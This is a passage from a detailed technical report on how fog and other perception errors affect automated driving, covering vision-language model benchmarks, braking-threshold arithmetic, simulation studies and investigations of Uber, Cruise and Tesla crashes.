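| Fog | 10.8% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Black patches | 17.8% | 15.3% | 2.5% |
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 4.2% | 20.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
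| Low light | 15.4% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Lower resolution | 5.9% | 1.8% | 4.1% |

Most corruptions suppressed warnings far more often than they created them. Fog did both about equally, which makes it worse for false alarms than every other corruption except black patches. This is one of the few results in which fog did not mainly hide objects.

The result is weaker evidence for phantoms than it looks. Richards compared each verdict with the model's verdict on the clean picture, not with what was actually on the road, so a new warning could be a false alarm or could correct an earlier miss. In fog, the best-fitting hazardous phrase stayed the same in 94.6% of pictures, while the best-fitting harmless phrase changed in about a quarter. Some of the new warnings may therefore have appeared because a foggy road looked less like "a clear road", even if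 it looked no more like a pedestrian.

Richards also measured how far each corruption moved the picture's list of numbers as a whole. The size of that movement had a rank correlation with the change in the hazard score of 0.71 for JPEG compression, but only 0.35 for fog. A check that looks only for unusual internal activity would therefore be a poor way to tell whether fog had changed the verdict.

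### Newer models and real fog

Tests from the second half of 2026 use newer models, and two of them include photographs of real fog. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) drew on K-Radar, a set of camera, lidar and radar recordings made in bad weather. One of its tasks was to judge whether a given sensor showed an object fully, partly or not at all. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, November 2026) tested six small open models with yes-or-no questions, using 16 foggy photographs from BDD100K and 24 taken on clear days.

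| Date and task | Model | Clear or normal weather | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, visibility of objects | GPT-5 | 39.6% | 37.8% |
| July 2026, visibility of objects | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| July 2026, visibility of objects | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.6% | 34.8% |
| November 2026, driving questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| November 2026, driving questions | InternVL3 8B | 82.5% | 66.2% |
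| November 2026, driving questions | LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.7% | 76.6% |
| November 2026, driving questions | SmolVLM 2.2B | 69.4% | 70.5% |
| November 2026, driving questions | PaliGemma 3B | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| November 2026, driving questions | Moondream 2B | 36.6% | 66.1% |

The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed in fog, but GPT-5's score was low to begin with. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. Gemini's scores may be inflated because Yan and colleagues used the same model to refine the labels and questions. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these scores do not measure the best systems of December 2026.

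Across all weather in the July 2026 test, GPT-5 chose the right cautious action 92% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always did. They were much worse at identifying the dangerous object or area, scoring 53% and 68% respectively. A model can score well on the first task by choosing to slow down whenever visibility is poor, even if it hasn't identified the danger.

Moondream scored higher in fog (66.1%) than in clear weather (36.6%) because it tends to answer yes. Over all the weather questions, it was right 76.0% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 46.5% when it was no. The correct answer to questions such as whether to use headlights is more often yes in bad weather, so this tendency raises its score there. When Gangisetty and colleagues asked models to explain their mistakes, the explanations included wet roads and blocked sightlines that were not in the picture.

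Gangisetty and colleagues also added artificial fog to clear photographs. This changed 16.7% of Moondream's answers, 39.6% of PaliGemma's, and an average of 32.5% across the six models. They treat a low figure as a sign that a model ignores the picture. That is reasonable for questions about headlights, where fog should change the answer. But when the question is whether a pedestrian is ahead, a low figure should count in the model's favour, because adding fog doesn't add or remove a person. A single rate of changed answers therefore can't separate sensible adjustments from phantom pedestrians.

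In another November 2026 study, *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das removed evidence instead of degrading it. They asked each question twice, once with the camera views and moments needed to answer it and once with some of them missing, when the correct response was to abstain. Five open models answered anyway in 30% (Gemma-4-12B) to 71% (LLaVA-OneVision-7B) of cases. With full evidence, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 83% of questions about an object's motion, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it on only about 1% of them. The images had no added fog, but dense fog poses the same problem by hiding evidence.

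### What the altered pictures leave out

The studies simulate fog in very different ways. For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues blended a layer of patchy random noise over the picture, regardless of distance. In real fog, a person 10 metres away remains much clearer than a car 80 metres away, as the haze model describes. Richards set fog density between 0.15 and 0.75. Neither scale converts to visibility in metres, so readers can't tell whether a given score reflects light mist or fog thick enough to close a motorway. The drop in the human score to 33% suggests that DriveBench's fog was severe.

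Adding artificial fog to a clear photograph also leaves its sunlit surfaces and sharp shadows in place. It usually doesn't add glow around headlights or droplets on the lens, so it may understate how often phantom detections occur, even where it exaggerates the loss of contrast. Real photographs of fog avoid this problem, but 16 are too few to measure the rate of a rare error.

Most of these tests use single images, and it can be impossible to judge from one picture whether a car is turning. Adding two earlier frames raised Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy on DriveBench's motion questions from 59% to 61% with clean images. For phantoms, it matters more whether the same false person persists from frame to frame, and tests on separate images can't measure this.

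A wrong answer also may not lead to a wrong action. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that errors in one component don't necessarily affect the whole system, and Xie and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to models that output a path. A car may not react to a phantom pedestrian on the pavement 80 metres away, but the same phantom in its lane at 30 metres could cause an emergency stop. Both errors would get the same hallucination score.

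## Tests of how false perceptions change the driving

A phantom pedestrian does harm only if the car reacts to it. Whether the car should react depends on how likely the pedestrian is to be real and how much worse it is to hit someone than to stop unnecessarily.

### The braking threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a person is in the car's path. Suppose that stopping for nobody costs $c_{\text{FP}}$ (the cost of a false positive), that driving into someone costs $c_{\text{FN}}$ (the cost of a false negative), and that correct decisions cost nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}$, and driving on has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{FN}}$. A planner that minimises expected cost brakes when

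$$p > \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}.$$

If we treat hitting a person as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, this formula gives a threshold of 1/1,001, which is the earlier figure of about 0.1%.

With a threshold this low, most of the stops near it are needless. Out of 1,000 stops at a probability of 0.1%, 999 are for nobody and one avoids hitting someone. This is reasonable if the harms of a collision and a needless stop are weighted correctly, but it also means that an unconvincing false detection can stop the car, since a probability of even 1% is ten times the threshold.

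Fog can bring a car to its braking threshold even when the car detects nothing. In the earlier illustration of false alarms, pedestrians were in the car's path in 0.1% of frames. If fog turns the image uniformly grey, the planner has only that base rate to go on, and 0.1% is almost exactly the probability at which the car should brake.

A car close behind raises the threshold for an emergency stop. If the risk of a rear-end crash increases the penalty for stopping from 1 to 50, the threshold becomes 50/1,050, or 4.8%, above the 3% chance in the earlier example.

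Many automatic brakes use fixed limits, which engineers set in advance according to how harmful they consider missed and unnecessary braking to be. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes simulated tests of a last-resort brake for vehicles that cut across the car's path. The brake triggered in 26,276 of 34,663 cases with an avoidable collision, missing 24%, and in 799 of 71,497 cases that needed no braking, or 1.1%. The designers tolerate the misses because the car's main driving system should deal with most crossing traffic first.

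Even a 1.1% rate of needless stops is high if harmless crossings are common. If one crossing in 100,000 would otherwise end in an avoidable collision, the brake would stop the car needlessly about 1,500 times for each collision it prevented. That is too many if a collision is counted as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The ratio may be better on real roads, since the harmless cases in the simulation probably came closer to a collision than most traffic does.

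### When a needless stop causes a crash

Much of the cost of a needless stop depends on who is behind. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) brakes at 6 m/s² for a phantom. It stops in

$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 75 \text{ metres}.$$

The driver behind is travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². That driver needs

$$30 \times 1.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 109 \text{ metres}.$$

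If the gap between the cars is 30 metres, or one second of driving at this speed, the second driver has only 30 + 75 = 105 metres to stop. The second car hits the first about 4.6 seconds after the braking starts, while moving about 21 km/h faster. If the gap is 60 metres, or two seconds, the driver has 135 metres and stops with 26 to spare.

The result depends heavily on how hard the front car brakes. The table gives the smallest gap that avoids a crash, with the same starting speed and the same braking by the second driver.

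| Braking of the front car | Gap needed with a 1.5 s reaction | Gap needed with a 2.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 6 m | 16 m |
| 6 m/s² | 34 m | 64 m |
| 8 m/s² | 53 m | 83 m |

Gentle braking therefore does little harm if a doubtful detection proves false, and it allows time for later frames to confirm or remove the detection. But a car braking at 3 m/s² needs 150 metres to stop, which is too far if the person is real and 80 metres away. The last column may be more realistic in fog, where the driver behind might notice faint brake lights late.

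In simulation, stopping for a phantom vehicle led to the expected rear-end crash. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of false lidar reflections, had the open-source system Autoware drive a car through a slow turn while a reflection appeared in the lidar data as another vehicle. Autoware stopped in all 20 runs with the phantom and in none of the 40 without it. The researchers then added a following car with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds. It hit the first car in all five runs with the phantom and in none of the nine without it. The collisions would have been minor because the first car slowed to about 7 km/h in the turn even without the phantom.

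In the runs without a follower, the typical halt lasted under a second. By the time the car halted, the detector's confidence had fallen too low to classify the phantom as a car, and Autoware had deleted the object from its list. The remaining lidar points still formed an obstacle, which Autoware displayed at one point as a pedestrian. Because Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the car's path, whatever its label, better classification alone would not have prevented these stops.

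A real object perceived in the wrong place can have the same effect. In simulations for *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), false data made a car in the next lane appear to be in the automated car's lane. The automated car braked needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost an average of 52% of its speed within a second. In tests of the opposite error, a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appeared to be outside it, which delayed the decision to brake in 4 of 10 cases.

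*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) compared phantom obstacles with missed cars in simulated highway driving. The automatic brake triggered when the estimated time to a collision fell below 1.2 seconds. When the car in front vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. One reason is that the software treated the reappearing car as a new object, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. Phantom obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of runs but no collisions with the phantoms.

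The count of zero collisions is uninformative because a car cannot collide with something that isn't there. Headway, the time between one car and the next, is a more useful measure. It fell below 1.2 seconds straight after the false braking in 38.7% of the affected runs. In nearly three quarters of the false stops, the phantom had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Objects that flickered in and out of the list made the car alternately brake and accelerate in about half the runs.

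The exact percentages deserve some caution because two of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. In the runs without injected errors, Ganiuly and colleagues report a minimum time to collision of 1.6 seconds, yet the brake, which has a limit of 1.2 seconds, triggered in 6.1% of them.

### Perception error models

Tests like these skip the sensors and alter what the planner receives. A perception error model does this systematically. It takes the true state of a simulated road, $W$, and returns the state that a car's perception system might report:

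$$\text{PEM}(W) = W + E \approx P(S(W)).$$

$S$ stands for the sensors, $P$ for the perception software and $E$ for the error, which may be a missing, shifted or extra object. A good model makes errors more likely where the real system makes them, such as far away or behind a lorry. It also makes them last a realistic length of time, since an error in one frame tends to recur in the next. Running such a model takes far less computing than simulating every laser pulse.

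Many of these models can't produce phantoms, such as a pedestrian on an empty road, because they start from the list of real objects and only drop or move them. A planner can pass thousands of such tests without being tested on the error in the fog example.

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer to imitate the mistakes of three camera-based detectors on real recordings from nuScenes. The transformer has 128 slots for false detections in addition to its slots for real objects. When the researchers removed the slots for false detections, its errors matched the real detector's less closely.

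They then tested a planner that had learned to drive by imitating people. For each scene, they searched for the errors most likely to make the planner's path hit something, considering only errors that were plausible under the model. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

| Detector imitated | Real detector output | Typical errors from the model | Worst plausible errors |
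|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| BEVFormer | 3.2% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| StreamPETR | 3.4% | 3.6% | 6.3% |

The worst increase was 85%, for BEVFormer. For DETR3D, the errors that caused these failures were no larger than the detector's ordinary errors. They mostly changed the car's speed rather than its steering, for example by making the planner brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic.

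Hanselmann and colleagues checked each planned path against recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the planner. When the planner brakes for no reason, the car behind doesn't respond, so the test probably overstates how often sudden braking leads to a crash. The test also doesn't separate phantoms from misplaced or missing objects. The size of the increase reflects a deliberate search for bad cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would occur in ordinary driving.

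The result still casts doubt on detector scores as a guide to safety. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes similar cases, in which perception errors that scored well on standard measures made the planner fail. When the researchers altered these errors slightly, the planner's failures disappeared faster than the scores changed. Two sets of detections with almost the same score can therefore lead to very different driving.

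### Six kinds of error at one crossing

Nascimento and colleagues chose their errors by hand instead of learning them from a detector, so they could compare phantoms with other kinds of false perception under the same conditions. The current version of their study, from November 2026, covers 18,356 simulated drives, 9,661 with injected errors and 8,695 without.

In every drive, an automated car approached a crossing without traffic lights from 250 metres away. Five other cars, which had right of way, approached on a one-way street at up to 54 km/h. The automated car's controller predicted when the crossing would be empty, chose the nearest gap it could reach without speeding, and adjusted the throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of that gap. Every drive, including the baseline, had some ordinary sensor error.

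The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The odds of a collision are the number of drives with a collision divided by the number without one. An odds ratio of 2 means an error doubled those odds compared with the baseline. The published statistics imply that about 1.3% of baseline drives ended in a collision. With that figure and the odds ratios, one can estimate the percentage of drives that ended in a collision for each type of error.

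| Injected error | What the controller received | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Drives with a collision, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car was missing | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 6.3% |
| Blind region | All cars in a strip 40° to 60° wide were missing | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | Cars' positions were rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 3.2% |
| Phantom | A car that did not exist was present | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 2.8% |
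| Latency | Data arrived 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 2.3% |
| Linear drift | Distances to the crossing were wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 1.9% |

Missed cars were clearly more dangerous than phantom cars here, since the two intervals don't overlap, but phantoms also more than doubled the odds of a real collision. A plausible explanation is that a phantom made a usable gap look occupied, so the controller aimed for another gap. If the phantom then disappeared, the controller changed its plan again, and the car could reach the crossing at the wrong moment.

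The odds of a collision also depended on which crossing car the error involved. With phantoms and misses combined, the odds were 6.1 times the baseline for errors involving the first car, 5.0 times for the second and 0.24 times for the third. For angular drift, a 25° rotation to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but no rotation to the left had a clear effect. These differences probably reflect the layout of this one crossing.

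#### Frequency and persistence

Nascimento and colleagues set the probability of an error at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. At 1% and 5%, collisions were about as common as in the baseline. The odds ratio for a collision rose to 2.36 at 10%, 3.47 at 25% and 8.53 at 50%.

The simulator used these probabilities to produce intermittent and permanent errors. For intermittent errors, it made a new random draw in every control cycle, about every 15 milliseconds, so the false perception flickered. For permanent errors, it drew once at the start, and the error either lasted the whole drive or never appeared. The odds ratio was 2.34 for intermittent errors and 3.86 for permanent ones.

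The second figure understates how dangerous a lasting error is. The five probabilities average about 18%, so roughly four out of five drives in the "permanent" group contained no injected error. If those drives had collisions as often as the baseline, about one in five of the drives with an error must have ended in a collision. That rate is an average over all six error types, not a rate for phantoms alone. A patch of mist resembles the permanent setting more than the flickering one.

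The same arithmetic is also a reason to doubt the study's other measure, the smallest distance between the automated car and a crossing car. This distance averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and 1.73 metres less with permanent errors. But errors were active in only about 18% of those drives, so even a distance of zero in every drive with an active error would have lowered the average by only about 1.6 metres. The drop was also about as large at the 1% setting as at the 25% setting. Something else must have differed between the baseline drives and the rest, so the collision figures are more reliable evidence. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the errors were active.

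#### What the crossing leaves out

All the phantoms were vehicles. A driving system would usually stop for a phantom pedestrian in its lane, rather than wait for the next gap as it would for a phantom car on a side street. The controller was also deliberately simple and received only coordinates.

More importantly, all five other vehicles were on the crossing street, so none could rear-end the automated car. The collision odds also don't count it as a failure when the car finds no safe gap and waits indefinitely. The experiment therefore measures most of the harm from missed objects but only part of the harm from phantoms, so the ratio of 5.20 to 2.23 shouldn't be read as a general comparison of the two.

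### A driving model in simulated fog

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) started with a foggy image, unlike the tests described so far, and followed its effect through to the planned path. The two researchers, both at NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters. The model takes images from several cameras and produces a short explanation and a path of 64 waypoints for the next 6.4 seconds.

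They altered each of 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways: four levels of image noise, two changes in brightness and two levels of fog, which simulated visibility of about 500 and 100 metres. For each of the 15,968 pairs of clean and altered scenes, they checked how far the path had moved and whether the explanation had changed, counting even a one-word difference as a change. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

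These distances are easy to misread. The measure appears to combine all 64 waypoints:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} d_t^2},$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the clean and altered paths at waypoint $t$. If the paths are the same distance $d$ apart at every waypoint, then $D = 8d$. So 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. This reading fits the study's other results. The model's paths were on average only about 2 metres from those of the human drivers, with or without the alterations, so they could hardly have been 22 metres apart at each point.

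Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat a value above 5 metres as unsafe and write that such deviations could carry a car across several lanes. On this reading, a value of 5 metres corresponds to a typical gap of only 0.6 metres. The gap can also lie along the road, for instance when the car plans to drive more slowly, which need not be dangerous.

| Alteration | Explanations that changed | Paths with $D$ above 5 m | Added distance from the human path | Correlation per scene |
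|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very mild noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.01 m | 0.64 |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.06 m | 0.64 |
| Bright image | 31.9% | 34.7% | 0.06 m | 0.56 |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.09 m | 0.50 |
| Moderate noise | 35.0% | 48.5% | 0.07 m | 0.50 |
| Dark image | 39.0% | 51.7% | 0.05 m | 0.48 |
| Heavy noise | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.15 m | 0.44 |
| Severe noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.30 m | 0.38 |

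Light fog changed no more explanations than ordinary camera sensor noise did. Part of the change may come from the model's random sampling of words, since a tiny change in probability can produce a different sentence even with the same random seed. Heavy fog changed twice as many explanations and moved nearly half of the paths by more than the limit, but the paths were on average only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. The human had driven in the original conditions, so the test counted it as an error if the model planned to slow down for the fog.

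#### Why the two correlations differ

The study reports two correlations between changed explanations and changed paths, 0.99 and 0.53. The 0.99 correlation is calculated from eight pairs of averages, one pair for each alteration. Averaging over 1,996 scenes removes nearly all the variation between individual scenes, so this correlation shows only that alterations that changed more explanations also moved the paths further on average.

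Explanations and paths could change at matching rates even if the two never changed in the same scene. For example, if a mild alteration to 100 scenes changes 20 explanations and 20 paths, and a severe one changes 50 of each, the rates match at both levels. But the 50 scenes with a new explanation could be exactly the 50 in which the path did not change.

The correlation of 0.53 rules this out, because it compares the explanation and the path scene by scene. Its square is 0.28, so whether the explanation changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far the path moved. This link is real but loose, and it matters more for anyone who wants to use changed reasoning as a warning on a particular drive. It also weakens as the images get worse (last column of the table). Neither correlation shows that the explanation controls the path, since the explanation and the path may both depend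 on the same misreading of the image.

#### What the explanations contained

Of the changed explanations, 98.9% involved a different action or object, so the changes were rarely harmless rewording. In one example, the model first kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, but after the image was altered, it failed to detect the vehicle and planned to stay in its lane because nothing important needed attention. Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not count how many changes introduced an object that wasn't there, so their study shows that fog can change the driving but not how often phantom objects are the reason. The explanations were worded as confidently for altered images as for clean ones.

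Producing an explanation seemed to help the model. When the researchers cut off the explanation, the model's average distance from the human path in heavy fog rose from 2.09 to 2.34 metres, with similar differences in all the other conditions. This contrasts with the earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning lowered some models' scores on unfamiliar images. However, the developers had trained Alpamayo R1 to produce an explanation with its path, so the interruption itself may have made the paths worse.

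The test was open-loop, so the model's plans never moved the car. In a real drive, a small mistake changes what the cameras see, and the next plan may correct the mistake or make it worse.

### How changes in conditions combine

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained policies, networks that turn camera images directly into steering and throttle, and let them control the car in VISTA, a simulator built from real recordings. Each drive lasted up to 200 steps, or just under seven seconds. The researchers varied five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They measured how far performance fell when one, two or three factors differed from the training data.

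| Change from training to test | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 29% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain and cars to animals | 22% |
| Autumn to summer and day to night | 69% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81% |

Darkness and urban surroundings each reduced performance by 31% on their own. If their effects were independent, the two together would reduce it by about 52%, but the measured drop was 29%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights at night make important edges visible again. By contrast, a change of season combined with nightfall reduced performance far more.

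Some of this pattern may come from the models rather than the roads. Only a policy trained in spring can show a drop from spring to summer, and the one the researchers describe was small, learned from five recordings, and was the weakest of three similar policies trained in different seasons. The figures for urban roads and darkness include much stronger policies trained in summer. The comparison would be cleaner if the researchers had tested the same kind of network, with the same amount of training data, on every combination.

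The type of network made a large difference. A small vision transformer trained from scratch averaged 57% across unfamiliar conditions, and a convolutional network averaged 40%. When the transformer received image features from BLIP-2, a large model already trained on internet data, it averaged 88% and kept nearly all of its performance with three factors changed. But each decision took about 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 72 km/h travels 47 metres. With features from CLIP, the transformer averaged 86% and took about a thirtieth of that time.

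Giving the small transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered its average from 57% to 49%. A longer view of the scene may therefore not remove false perceptions by itself, although the researchers note that they combined the frames in a simple way.

Mallak and Maalouf did not test fog, and the mild effect of rain is a poor guide to fog's effect. Moderate rain leaves most outlines intact, while fog increasingly hides them with distance, so darkness may be the closer comparison. They also did not record whether a policy failed because it reacted to something that wasn't there. Their results matter for fog mainly because other conditions usually change along with it. Adding fog to a picture taken on a summer afternoon changes only the weather, but a foggy drive before dawn in November also changes the light and the season, and the combined effect can't be reliably predicted from the separate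 ones.

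## Crashes, investigations and complaints from public roads

Researchers can choose the error in a simulation and repeat the drive without it, but after a real crash, investigators must work out from the damage what the software reported. They can usually do this only if the company shares its internal records. Uber shared its records after a fatal crash in 2018, so the public can follow the perception error in that crash almost from one tenth of a second to the next.

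### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, so fog and rain did not contribute to the crash. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

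The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was nearly 110 metres ahead. The software then kept changing its label for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
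| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary.

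Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It then usually went back to predicting that she would stand still. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a bicycle would, but neither prediction put her in front of the Volvo.

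Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before the impact. A tracker that kept her earlier positions whenever her label changed could probably have shown that she was crossing the road. The design also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only for an object it had continuously labelled as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

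The car had been detecting something since 5.6 seconds before the impact, but misclassified it. This error did far more harm than a wrong label usually does, because the software also used the label to predict where the obstacle would go.

#### The delay against false alarms

The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

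After that second, the system could brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was supposed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was still travelling at 63 km/h.

The one-second delay was only part of the problem, because the car would not have braked hard even without it. To stop within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 41 metres, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the software still placed the woman in the next lane. By the time the software detected the emergency, the car could no longer avoid the collision within those limits, and so the software would not have commanded hard braking.

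Harder braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact. Police estimated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. From its speed of 19.3 metres per second at the start of the delay, it could have stopped in

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 21 \text{ metres},$$

and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Brakes take a moment to build up force. If they had taken 0.3 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 31 km/h.

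The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, its brake prevented the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

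Uber had reason to worry about sudden stops. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB report doesn't establish in how many of these 25 cases the test car had braked needlessly, so 25 is not a count of phantom stops.

Uber relied on the operator to brake for real hazards while the software checked for false ones, so the delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road. In Tempe, the operator spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when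 it can't avoid the collision.

### San Francisco, 2023

A driving system can also misread an event. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. According to Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to review the crash, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact.

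The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off again with the woman beneath it and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

The car pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state intended for a vehicle that can't safely continue. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the door but dangerous when a person is under the car. A fallback manoeuvre therefore doesn't remove the danger of a false perception if the software chooses the manoeuvre using that same perception.

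### Missed vehicles in glare, fog and dust

The largest current investigation of driving software in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. FSD relies on cameras alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a preliminary inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the stage that typically precedes a recall.

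NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its figure of about 2.4 million vehicles is for the preliminary inquiry. The later engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency's crash count was still nine in July 2026.

The investigation centres on what Tesla calls degradation detection, the software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla developed this software when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle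 ahead or never detected it.

These are missed detections, the opposite of phantoms. They loosely match the FogDrive results, in which simulated fog mainly hid vehicles from the camera. NHTSA links the nine crashes to glare, fog and airborne dust without counting them separately, and glare can blind a camera in a different way from fog. The inquiry also focuses on failures to detect poor visibility, so it was unlikely to include many phantoms.

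Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which suggests that the other six would probably have happened anyway. Tesla has also announced a method it calls direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the effect of glare. As of March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

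When the agency upgraded the inquiry, Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, Transport Topics reported. The agency then sent the company 24 detailed requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a deadline of 12 August 2026. Among other things, it asked Tesla for:

- the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare
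- the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the data used to train and test its degradation software
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The agency also asked whether several public statements were accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Musk made that claim in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The investigation appears to have led to no recall or closing decision by early December 2026.

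### Phantom braking in sunshine

Complaints about phantom braking, in which an automated system brakes with no real hazard ahead, far outnumber the known crashes involving these missed vehicles. In 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Over nine months, 354 people had complained that their cars braked suddenly at highway speed while using adaptive cruise control or other driver assistance. Some said it happened repeatedly on a single drive.

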